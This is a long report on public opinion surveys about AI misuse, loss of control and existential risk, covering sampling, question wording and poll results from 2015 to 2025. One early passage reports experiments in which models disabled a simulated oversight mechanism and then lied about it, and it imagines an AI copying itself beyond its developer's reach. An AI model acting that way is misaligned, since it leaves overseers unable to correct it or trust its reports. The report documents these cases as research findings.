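# Public opinion on AI misuse and existential risk: what surveys have asked, what they have left out, and why it matters

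## The two risks and how surveys measure opinion about them

Researchers study public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through surveys. Most questions so far have covered how much people have heard about AI, whether they trust it, what it will do to jobs, and how they feel about particular uses such as medical diagnosis or driverless cars. Fewer have covered the risk that people will deliberately use AI to do harm or the risk that advanced AI will threaten humanity's survival. More pollsters asked about both risks in 2023 and again in September 2026. The answers can influence government. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) notes that US policy and strategy documents on AI frequently cite survey results.

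### Misuse, loss of control and existential risk

Malicious use, or misuse, is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by having a chatbot write scam messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, also lists blackmail, cyberattacks, manipulation of opinion, and help with biological and chemical weapons. The evidence for these is uneven. Scams and blackmail are well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

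Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction and reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. Such cases remain hypothetical. An example would be a system that copies itself to servers its developer cannot reach and keeps pursuing a goal nobody intended. Models have shown parts of this behaviour in laboratory experiments. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", they disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Experts disagree widely about where this could lead. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. Pollsters therefore cannot score the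 public's answers about this risk as right or wrong.

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world in which people survived but AI systems made every important decision and could never be displaced. Most polls leave out the second outcome because they ask only about extinction or "the end of the human race".

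Misuse and loss of control describe how harm comes about, whereas existential risk describes how large and lasting it is, so the categories overlap. Most misuse comes nowhere near threatening humanity's survival, but if a terrorist used AI to build a deadly and contagious enough pathogen, that misuse could become existential. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that AI's growing ability in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since a person might instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control.

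The overlap between the two risks makes some survey answers hard to interpret. Someone who agrees that AI could end the human race may be picturing a machine that no one can switch off, or a terrorist using AI to develop a weapon in a laboratory. Unless the question specifies a cause, researchers can't tell which one the respondent had in mind.

### Samples, weights and the margin of error

Pollsters infer the views of millions of people from the answers of perhaps a thousand. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, draws home addresses at random from a nearly complete postal list and invites people by mail to join a panel that answers questionnaires online. Pew knows the chance of selecting each address, but nobody knows the chance that the person who opens the letter will agree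 to take part. An opt-in panel, by contrast, consists of volunteers whom survey companies recruit through advertisements, search engines and websites that reward people for completing surveys.

Neither kind of sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose women make up 60% of a sample but 50% of the population. Each woman's answer counts as 50/60, or 0.83, of a response, and each man's as 50/40, or 1.25. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men worry about AI-designed weapons, weighting lowers the overall share who worry from 62% to 60%. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster includes. A volunteer panel with the right mix of ages and sexes may still contain too many people who spend their days online, and they may well see AI differently from everyone else.

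Chance also plays a part, because another random sample would have given a slightly different result. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half. For 1,000 respondents, 0.25/1,000 has a square root of 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. A result of 50% thus comes with a range of about 47% to 53%, and if the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true figure. Smaller groups fare worse: for 200 young adults within the same poll the margin is 6.9 points. To be reasonably confident that opinion has moved between two polls of 1,000, one needs a change of about 4.4 points. Weighting usually widens all of these margins somewhat.

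The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection and covers only error due to chance. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* shows how large other errors can be. It compared six American samples of about 5,000 people each, surveyed in 2021 and weighted in the same way, against 28 benchmarks on matters such as voting, health and work, mostly from government surveys. The three probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the three opt-in samples by 5.8, while the formula gives a margin of only 1.4 points for a sample of 5,000. Much of the opt-in error seems to have come from "bogus respondents", who made little effort to answer truthfully and usually chose "Yes". About 8% of adults in the opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. If a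 survey asked whether AI will destroy humanity, such respondents could add several points to the share answering yes.

Much of what researchers know about public opinion on AI comes from volunteers. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 112 studies in AI SHARE, a database of AI survey questions, only 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. The label "representative" doesn't help readers much, because Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found that the 14 claiming representative samples used the term inconsistently.

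### Prompted, open-ended and list questions

A prompted question, such as "How concerned are you that AI could cause human extinction?", names the risk and asks for a reaction. An open-ended question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", lets people answer in their own words. A list question gives people several risks to rate, rank or choose from.

Whether a question offers a list of answers can change the result by more than sampling error does. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment after the 2008 US presidential election, in which people named the one issue that had mattered most to their vote. When the economy appeared in a list of five issues, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when there was no list. Only 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those answering freely. A survey that leaves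 a risk off its list of AI worries will therefore understate how many people worry about it.

How broadly an option is described can also affect how many people choose it. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. The other half were offered "the war on terrorism" instead of foreign policy, and 52% chose it. Reporting only some of the answers can also mislead. In a British survey that Dreksler and colleagues give as an example, 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought that risks and benefits were equal. Leaving out the 43% would make pessimists look like the largest group.

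### Opinions on things that do not exist

A non-attitude is an answer made up on the spot by someone who had no prior opinion. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) recounts that the correlation between people's answers in one round and the next was low, around 0.3 to 0.5, although the overall division of opinion hardly changed. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have agreed less if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many had no opinion and were in effect choosing at random. Critics replied that people had real opinions, which imprecise questions recorded badly.

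Experiments with obscure and invented laws avoided part of this dispute, because respondents could hardly have had an opinion about them beforehand. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about two pieces of legislation that almost nobody had heard of, and 26% to 31% took a side. In Cincinnati, George Bishop and colleagues asked about a law that did not exist, and 33% took a side. Later British figures are lower. Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, describes a YouGov poll on a fictitious act in which 9% supported repeal and 9% opposed it. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that 15% supported or opposed an invented "Monetary Control Bill" and 11% an invented "Agricultural Trade Bill". Their questions included a neutral middle option, which some uncertain people probably chose.

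People seldom chose these answers at random. Sturgis and Smith argue that people work out what the question probably means and then answer based on party loyalty and current debates. In the American case, someone might assume that a Monetary Control Act was meant to control inflation and support it for that reason, though the real act dealt with bank regulation. People who reported more interest in politics were more likely to give such an opinion, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to.

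Someone who has never considered whether AI could end humanity can do the same, drawing on a film or their view of technology companies. The answer may be sincere and even stable, but it rests on very little thought about extinction. Subtracting 15% or 33% from a poll result would not correct for this, because AI is real and gives people far more to base an answer on than a made-up bill does. People can also have opinions on familiar subjects without knowing much about them. Smith cites a Gallup poll in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget, although a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced and only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was.

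Offering "don't know" as an explicit option typically raises the share choosing it by 20 to 25 points. This helps screen out people who have no opinion, but imperfectly. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers judged that 45% of the "don't knows" came from people who were torn between the alternatives rather than people with no view. Smith concludes that opinions probably lie on a continuum, from settled convictions through loose impressions to no opinion at all, and that they tend to be firmer on issues that matter to the respondent.

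### Acquiescence, order and salience

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. According to Pew Research Center, it is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents and when an interviewer is present. The usual remedy is to replace a question like "Do you agree that AI threatens humanity?" with a choice between two opposing statements. It is hard to predict how much acquiescence inflates a given result. In Britain, the invented monetary bill drew twice as many supporters as opponents, while the agricultural bill split opinion evenly.

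Order effects arise when earlier questions change the answers to later ones. In December 2008, 78% of Americans told Pew that they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but the figure was 88% among those who had just rated President Bush's performance. Survey researchers call an order effect a contrast effect when it makes answers differ more, and an assimilation effect when it makes them more similar. In an example of assimilation from November 2008, 66% said that Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, but 81% said so after being asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. Open-ended questions are especially prone to order effects because people repeat ideas from earlier questions, so Pew generally puts them near the start. Shuffling the items in a list spreads the effect evenly but doesn't remove it. Schuman and Presser, in a passage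 quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, wrote that context effects "can be very large" and "are difficult to predict". Some did not reappear when they repeated their experiments.

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs against other issues. People can be concerned about an issue that has little salience for them. A parent may truthfully say that an AI-designed pandemic is very worrying, then not think of it again for a year, but think about the rent every day. Prompted questions measure concern and give almost no information about salience. Open-ended questions are better for measuring salience, though they miss worries that people hold but don't happen to mention. In 2008, for example, only 35% of voters mentioned the economy unprompted, but presumably most of the others cared about it too.

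### Six things a risk question can measure

"Are people afraid of AI?" can turn into at least six different survey questions. The wordings below are illustrations.

| What it measures | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | How much have you heard about criminals using AI for fraud? | Whether the person believes it or minds |
| Perceived likelihood | How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next 50 years? | Whether the person ever worries about it |
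| Perceived severity | If terrorists used AI to make a pathogen, how serious would the harm be? | How probable the person thinks it is |
| Worry | How worried are you about losing control of AI? | Whether other things worry the person more |
| Priority | Which of these problems should the government tackle first? | How strongly the person feels about any of them |
| Policy preference | Should companies have to prove that an AI system is safe before releasing it? | The reason for the answer |

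None of these can substitute for another. A person may put the chance of extinction at 1% and still worry about it a great deal because the loss would be total, while regarding AI-written scams as certain but only annoying. Another person may have heard a lot about extinction and think it's nonsense. Dreksler and colleagues make the general point that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. In AI SHARE, 88% of the questions from public opinion studies are about knowledge and beliefs, and only 4% are about emotions.

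People rank issues relative to one another, so someone extremely worried about AI may rank it lower than someone only mildly worried does, if other issues seem more pressing to them. A high ranking also doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge of the issue. In the Gallup poll on the budget, 65% of those who called a balanced budget very important knew that the budget was unbalanced, compared with 85% of those who thought the matter unimportant.

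Policy preferences are perhaps the easiest survey answers to read too much into. A respondent who dismisses the risk of extinction may favour strict safety tests because of fraud, and one who expects extinction may oppose a national pause because other countries would carry on. Support also depends on whether the question mentions a downside. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A poll question about safer AI that mentions no downside is more like the first question.

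## How often surveys have asked about these risks

Researchers have not yet counted how many survey questions about AI concern malicious use or existential risk, but reviews of the research and the questionnaires of individual surveys give a fair idea. Surveys have asked about AI-enabled cyberattacks and other misuse since at least 2018. Questions about human extinction appear mainly in one-off polls from 2023 onwards, and surveys that repeat the same questions every year have mostly left them out.

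### The AI SHARE database

AI SHARE, a collection of English-language questions from published polls, surveys and survey experiments, is the natural source for counting how often surveys have asked about these risks. Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab built it with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Michigan and Emory University. The first version contains 1,872 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. Dreksler and colleagues base their figures on the 189 studies that surveyed the public. The rest surveyed experts, researchers or workers in particular industries.

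For every question, the database records the type of AI, the sector and the topic, so the team could work out how many questions concern misuse or extinction, but its published breakdowns do not include that number. They show that most questions are about AI in general, and that the next largest group is about AI in a particular field. The breakdown into beliefs, emotions and behaviour can't be used to find the number either, because a question about extinction could fall into any of the three.

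Even a count by topic would miss many of the relevant polls. Academic articles and working papers account for 174 of the database's 189 surveys (92%). Only 15 come from polling firms, think tanks and other organisations, which have asked many of the questions about extinction. The database also ends in 2023, when polls on the subject began to multiply. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that the team was adding newer studies and improving its classification, so better figures may become available.

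### What the reviews cover

The AI SHARE figures appear in a much longer overview of public attitudes, which the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published in January 2025. Dreksler and colleagues did not search systematically for studies, and they concentrated on North America and Europe, especially the United States and the United Kingdom. They sort the literature into six themes, one of which covers all of AI's risks and benefits, including misuse and extinction.

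They cite seven works on catastrophic and extinction risks, all dated 2023 or 2024. One comes from an advocacy group, the Campaign for AI Safety, which disclosed little about its methods or the quality of its sample. By comparison, they cite more than 30 works on machines taking people's jobs, which they describe as arguably the risk that academics have studied most. They also list five earlier reviews. One summarises 45 surveys of Americans, another draws together 11, and the other three cover knowledge and trust, healthcare, and survey methods.

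*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) gives a somewhat different impression. Its short summary of earlier surveys names both existential threats and job losses as risks that concern Americans, and cites three works for each. Someone who reads mainly American polls could reasonably conclude that existential threats are well covered.

A larger review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), found very little on advanced AI. It covered 251 works published between 2011 and 2025, more than half of them in 2023 or 2024. The researchers searched Google Scholar and Crossref for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" together with phrases such as "public attitudes". They ranked the more than 1,000 results by how well the titles and abstracts matched the search, and shortlisted about 150. They found the rest of the 251 in the reference lists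 of works they had already read.

The largest group of works in the review by Biały and colleagues, with 99, deals with general perceptions of AI and trust in it. Security follows with 29, healthcare with 26, public administration with 21 and automated decision-making with 18. None of the categories is about misuse or existential risk. The sector categories, including security, cover organisations' uses of AI, such as facial recognition or military systems, so a study of how people feel about criminals using AI would not fit easily into any category. Biały and colleagues also note that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, is "almost absent from the empirical studies".

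The review's search method may explain part of that absence. None of the search phrases mentioned artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, extinction or existential risk, and a paper about "beliefs" on extinction might have ranked too low to make the shortlist. A study of general attitudes could also include a question about extinction and still be counted only as a general study. The review therefore shows that few academics have focused a public opinion study on advanced AI, but it can't show how many have included a question about it in a broader study.

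Tahaei and colleagues' review of 44 survey papers is even less useful for counting, because it looked at methods and did not sort the questions by topic. It does show that academic surveys are typically small, with a median sample of 607 participants. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 4.0 percentage points. In 38 of the 44 papers, the researchers had no feedback from participants while designing the survey, so respondents had little influence over which risks it covered.

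### Surveys that repeat their questions

Only a recurring survey can show whether fear of a risk is growing. Pew Research Center has asked Americans about AI repeatedly since 2021, but its questionnaires have covered some risks more often than others.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025) reports an August 2024 survey that asked 5,410 adults how concerned they were about seven things. Two of these, "AI being used to impersonate people" and "People's personal information being misused by AI", come under misuse. The first clearly belongs there, but the second is less clear because it describes AI itself as doing the misusing, and a respondent might just as well think of a company that is careless with data. Pew prints earlier results for questions it has asked before but gives none for these two, so it apparently first asked them in August 2024.

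The same survey asked how likely it was that, within 20 years, AI would "think on its own" or "cause major harm to humans". These were the closest it came to asking about loss of control and extinction, but neither question was very close. An AI could think on its own and still follow instructions, and "major harm" could mean extinction, mass unemployment or a series of fatal car crashes.

In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025) split the sample in two and asked those in one half who rated the risks of AI as high to explain why in their own words. This let them bring up misuse or extinction themselves. The questionnaire also has two questions about control, but they concern how much say people have over the use of AI in their own lives. The questions about crime cover AI's use by investigators, specifically how big a role it should play in finding suspects,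 benefit fraud and financial crime.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (February 2026) covers the pace of AI development, the security of personal information, confidence in regulation, chatbots, and household devices such as AI doorbells and vacuum cleaners. None of the released questions concerns misuse, loss of control or extinction, although Pew held some questions back. Coverage of these risks evidently doesn't grow steadily from one edition to the next, even as AI becomes more capable.

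In 2023, the third wave of the British government's Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey asked people to choose up to three greatest risks from a list of nine. According to Dreksler and colleagues, the list included humans losing control over AI and the use of AI for cybercrime and terrorism. It did not include extinction. Two other British surveys were more general. The business department's tracker, from 2019 to 2022, covered awareness of AI, interest in it, feelings about its impact, and particular applications. The Office for National Statistics asked about people's use of AI, whether they could recognise it, and whether it brought more benefits than risks.

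Academics in the United States have run recurring surveys too. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and compared some of the results with their 2022 survey. They asked how risky AI was for society, for the average American and for the respondent. They also asked whether AI would have harmful unintended consequences, a wording that excludes deliberate misuse. Their closest question to loss of control was whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey that ran weekly from 2020 through 2022 and later became daily and automated. Its only question is how much people oppose or support the development of AI.

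The table shows which of these surveys have included each risk. It also covers the World Risk Poll, a global survey, and two sets of YouGov trackers, one on robots' intelligence and one on people's fear that machines will take over their kind of work. The entries for YouGov, the World Risk Poll and the British surveys are based on descriptions by Dreksler and colleagues, so later editions of those surveys may have added questions that the table doesn't show.

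| Survey | Edition | Malicious use | Loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US | August 2024 | Yes: impersonation, misuse of personal information | No | No; the closest item is "major harm to humans" |
| Pew Research Center, US | February 2026 | No | No | No |
| Eom and colleagues, US | October 2025 | No | No | No |
| *Support for AI Development*, US | Since 2020 | No | No | No |
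| YouGov trackers on robots and work, US and Britain | To 2024 | No | No | No |
| Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey, UK | 2023 | Yes: cybercrime and terrorism | Yes | No |
| Business department's tracker, Britain | 2019 to 2022 | No | No | No |
| Office for National Statistics, Britain | To 2024 | No | No | No |
| World Risk Poll, worldwide | 2019 and 2021 | No | No | No |

The table omits several well-known series, those of Gallup, the Associated Press-NORC Center, Ipsos, the European Union's Eurobarometer, and the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes. Any of them may contain a question on misuse or extinction. YouGov also runs a broader survey on AI in the United States, which has repeated at least some of its questions. YouGov's *Survey* (2026), with 1,099 adult citizens, shows how much space other subjects take up. It has at least six questions on AI's effects on work,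 and asks people to compare AI with professionals at 22 tasks, from translating languages to stand-up comedy, both now and in a decade. When asked how they felt about advances in AI, 23% chose "scared" among other answers, but that question didn't cover what scared them.

In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that they knew of no tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States. This was slightly overstated, because a weekly survey had started in 2020. Three months later, several of the same researchers wrote more narrowly that there was no comprehensive, long-running tracker. The United States now has more regular surveys about AI than it did two years ago. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 Americans each, from February to March and June to July 2026, with a shared core of questions and a probability-based panel.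 The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker* reached its fourth wave in the winter of 2025–26, with a focus on how AI assistants are changing communication. If any of these surveys regularly asked the same question about extinction or misuse, researchers could properly track opinion on that risk.

### One-off polls and academic experiments

One-off polls have covered both risks better. Dreksler and colleagues describe eight surveys on how people weigh the risks of AI against each other. In one, Germans answered in their own words. The other seven named particular risks, and among those:

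- at least six included some form of malicious use, such as cyberattacks or AI-enabled bioweapons;
- at least three included loss of control, or AI acting against human values and intentions;
- at least two included extinction.

This tally is rough, because the overview is not a systematic sample of polls and doesn't always give the full list of risks that a survey offered. The order is still plausible, since misuse covers familiar things such as hacking, and a survey can list it without mentioning superhuman machines. Six of the eight surveys date from 2023, and four of those six asked Americans, alone or alongside people elsewhere, about misuse or at least one of the less common risks.

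Academic surveys had asked about both large-scale harm from AI and its misuse by 2018. Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* reproduces the questionnaire of a survey of 2,000 American adults from that year, which included a question about global risks. It defined a global risk as an uncertain event that could do significant harm to at least 10% of the world's population, a threshold far short of extinction. Each respondent considered five risks drawn at random from a longer list, which ranged from climate change to harmful consequences of AI. The survey also asked about AI-enabled cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation.

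More recent academic work has started to treat the larger risks as ordinary survey topics. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that surveyed people before and after they read a packet of texts. One of its five groups of questions was about loss of human control. The others covered responsibility for harm, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall impact on society. The researchers chose these topics because they come up often in public debate.

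*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) makes existential risk its main subject. The researchers polled the audience at a Harvard University event before and after a conversation about the arguments. They asked how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was, a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The study adds to the number of academic questions about existential risk, but it reveals little about what most people think because those who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to resemble the general public.

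### Coverage outside North America and Europe

The gap is widest outside the West. AI SHARE contains only English-language questions, and most of its studies surveyed the general US adult population. The Manchester review was not designed to focus on one country, but 28.3% of the works it covered concerned the United States. Germany followed with 9.6%, the United Kingdom with 9.2%, China with 8.4%, Australia and Japan with 6.0% each, and India and South Korea with 5.6% each. None of these eight countries is in Africa or Latin America.

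The people who design the surveys come from a similarly narrow range of places. Tahaei and colleagues found that only six of the 44 papers they reviewed had an author from the Global South, and that 11 had no author from the country where the study took place. They argue that surveys on AI often build in Western assumptions about ethics and social values. A list of risks written in California or London might leave out the misuse that people in Lagos or Dhaka worry about most.

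In October and November 2023, a survey in 21 countries asked about the use of AI for malicious purposes, and Dreksler and colleagues also cite it among the works on catastrophic and extinction risks. Ipsos surveyed people in 31 countries that year, asking about subjects such as jobs and whether AI products made them nervous. Results from one country are a poor guide to another, since people in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans or Britons are. An American poll on extinction therefore can't make up for the lack of an Indian one.

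The World Risk Poll could fill much of this gap because it surveys about 150,000 people every two years, with at least 1,000 in each country. In 2019 and 2021 it asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years, but did not specify the kind of harm. The 2023 results appear to contain nothing about AI.

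## Questions about human extinction and loss of control

Pollsters have asked Americans since at least 2015 whether AI might wipe out humanity. The share giving a fearful answer has ranged from 4% to about three-quarters, mostly because the questions asked people to judge different things, though opinion has also shifted over the years. Nearly all of these polls were American, and nearly all named the danger and asked people to react to it.

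### From 2015 to early 2023

The Monmouth University Poll provides the longest comparison. In 2015 it first asked people how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 44% were very or somewhat worried while 55% were not. In the Monmouth University Poll (2023), which surveyed a random national sample of 805 adults, 55% were worried. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 3.5 points. If the earlier sample was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than 5 points, so the 11-point rise was very probably real.

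Americans were about as pessimistic about AI in general in 2023 as in 2015. In 2023, 73% expected machines that could think for themselves to hurt jobs and the economy, and 56% expected intelligent machines to make life worse overall. ChatGPT came out a few weeks before the 2023 poll and may have made the larger danger easier to imagine, but two polls eight years apart can't show when opinion about it changed.

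In a 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely various global risks were within ten years. Respondents placed harmful consequences of AI among the least likely, even though a risk could count as global while falling far short of extinction. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about the long-run effect of machines that could do almost everything humans can, and 12% chose the worst answer offered, which mentioned possible human extinction.

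These results are compatible with Monmouth's. Someone can worry that AI will eventually threaten humanity and still think an AI disaster in the next ten years is less likely than a war or a water shortage.

In 2019 the pollster Scott Rasmussen found that 57% of 1,004 registered voters considered AI a threat to the human race, and about 16% called it a very serious one. KREM, a television station in Spokane, reported that the other 43% saw no threat, so its figures don't account for people who didn't know. KREM also said Americans were becoming more afraid of AI, although a single poll can't show a change.

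### The polls of 2023

Pollsters took up the subject in 2023, when warnings from the industry were prominent. In March, well-known technologists called for a pause in the largest AI experiments. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

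The largest poll was in April, when YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In total, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). In a second YouGov poll that month, at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults online on 14 April. It aimed to replicate YouGov's poll "conceptually", examining the same opinions without copying every question. It asked about extinction within 10 and 50 years, and which cause of extinction people thought most likely. Only 4% named AI, compared with 42% who named nuclear war.

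After the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with it, and 59% did. This is compatible with only 4% naming AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, because a person who thinks nuclear war is more likely can still want governments to work on AI. The statement's wording may also have raised agreement, since it supports a cause that sounds responsible and places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which people already take seriously.

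Rethink Priorities also asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Many people evidently thought extinction very unlikely, while the rest spread their answers over much higher numbers, so either figure alone would give the wrong impression. Some of the high answers may be non-attitudes, since few people have ever had a reason to estimate such a probability.

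In May, a Reuters/Ipsos poll produced a higher figure than YouGov's. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* reports that 61% of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* gives the sample as 4,415 adults. A threat to humanity's future is a broader idea than human extinction and could include mass unemployment or the collapse of democracy. The Hill also rephrased it as a threat to "human civilization".

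WIOD's *Poll* (2023), from a Miami radio station, reports an August YouGov survey in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. These figures are about 30 points higher than April's, but the questions differed, so the gap doesn't show that fear grew by that much. The April question was how concerned people were that AI *will* end the human race. The August question was only whether it *could* someday threaten to, and a person who considers this barely possible can truthfully say yes.

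Public First, a London polling company, asked that year about a breakdown of civilisation, another broad outcome. People could survive a breakdown and later rebuild, so it would not necessarily mean extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future.

### YouGov's repeated question

YouGov has asked its question about the end of the human race several times, which makes it the best available measure of change since 2023. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reports that 36% of 1,110 adults surveyed between 27 November and 3 December 2024 were very or somewhat concerned, down ten points from April 2023. The figure was 49% among those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Although respondents rated their own knowledge, this suggests that worry about extinction is not limited to people unfamiliar with AI.

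YouGov (2025) then found a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. The June poll surveyed 1,112 adult citizens from YouGov's opt-in panel, 16% of whom were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov puts the margin of error at approximately 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

so the six-point rise only just exceeds what chance could explain. It is more believable because other answers moved in the same direction. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society went from 40% to 47%, and the share very concerned about deepfakes, meaning fake video and audio, from 58% to 63%. This differs from what happened at Monmouth, where fear for human existence grew on its own. In 2025 it may have been one part of a broader turn against AI.

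YouGov's article reported an increase, which was correct for the three months since March. But over the two years since April 2023, concern had fallen from 46% to 36% and then risen to 43%. Fear of extinction had probably been at least as common in the spring of 2023, though someone who saw only the 2025 polls would think it was new and rising. The comparison with 2023 is slightly less reliable than those between later polls, because YouGov asked the question last in a three-question poll that year and the samples covered slightly different populations.

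In another YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. That question doesn't belong in this series because it didn't mention AI, and people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. The result is close to the 43% of June 2025, but that could easily be a coincidence.

In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%), and one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. YouGov labels this a tracking question, so later results should show whether AI moves up the list. The 16% isn't comparable with the 4% from Rethink Priorities, because people who may choose three causes will choose AI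 more often than people who must name the single most likely one.

The limit of three also meant that choosing one cause left fewer choices for the others. Democrats chose AI slightly less often than Republicans did (12% compared with 18%), but this may be because many had used up their choices on other causes, not because they feared AI less. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change and 35% chose a pandemic, compared with 12% and 19% of Republicans.

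### "AI will destroy humanity"

In October 2025, more than half of Americans said that AI would probably destroy humanity. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults from 23 to 27 October, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Respondents rated how likely each of five predictions was to "come true at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task that a human can | 22% | 64% |
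| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 63% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 53% |

The second row is one of the few poll results that concern loss of control directly, but the third row makes it hard to take at face value. The two figures, 63% and 61%, add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have rated it likely both that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control and that it would never become more intelligent than humans. Both could be true, since a machine might be hard to control because it is fast or has copied itself widely, but it is doubtful that many respondents had reasoned this way.

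The previous question in the survey raises a similar problem. Asked about AI's effect on humanity as a whole, 47% expected it to be mostly negative, 29% equally positive and negative, and 10% mostly positive, while 13% weren't sure. So at least 6% of the sample thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not say its effect on humanity would be mostly negative.

Acquiescence is one possible explanation, since a majority called each of the five predictions likely, whether it was hopeful or frightening. Another is the apparent lack of a "not sure" option. The published results for these predictions have no such column, so people who had just said they weren't sure about AI's effect on humanity apparently had to call humanity's destruction likely or unlikely. Someone who merely thought it might happen could easily choose "somewhat likely." The 20% who chose "very likely" are perhaps a better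 guide to how many Americans seriously expected that outcome, though even that group will include some careless answers, because YouGov uses an opt-in panel.

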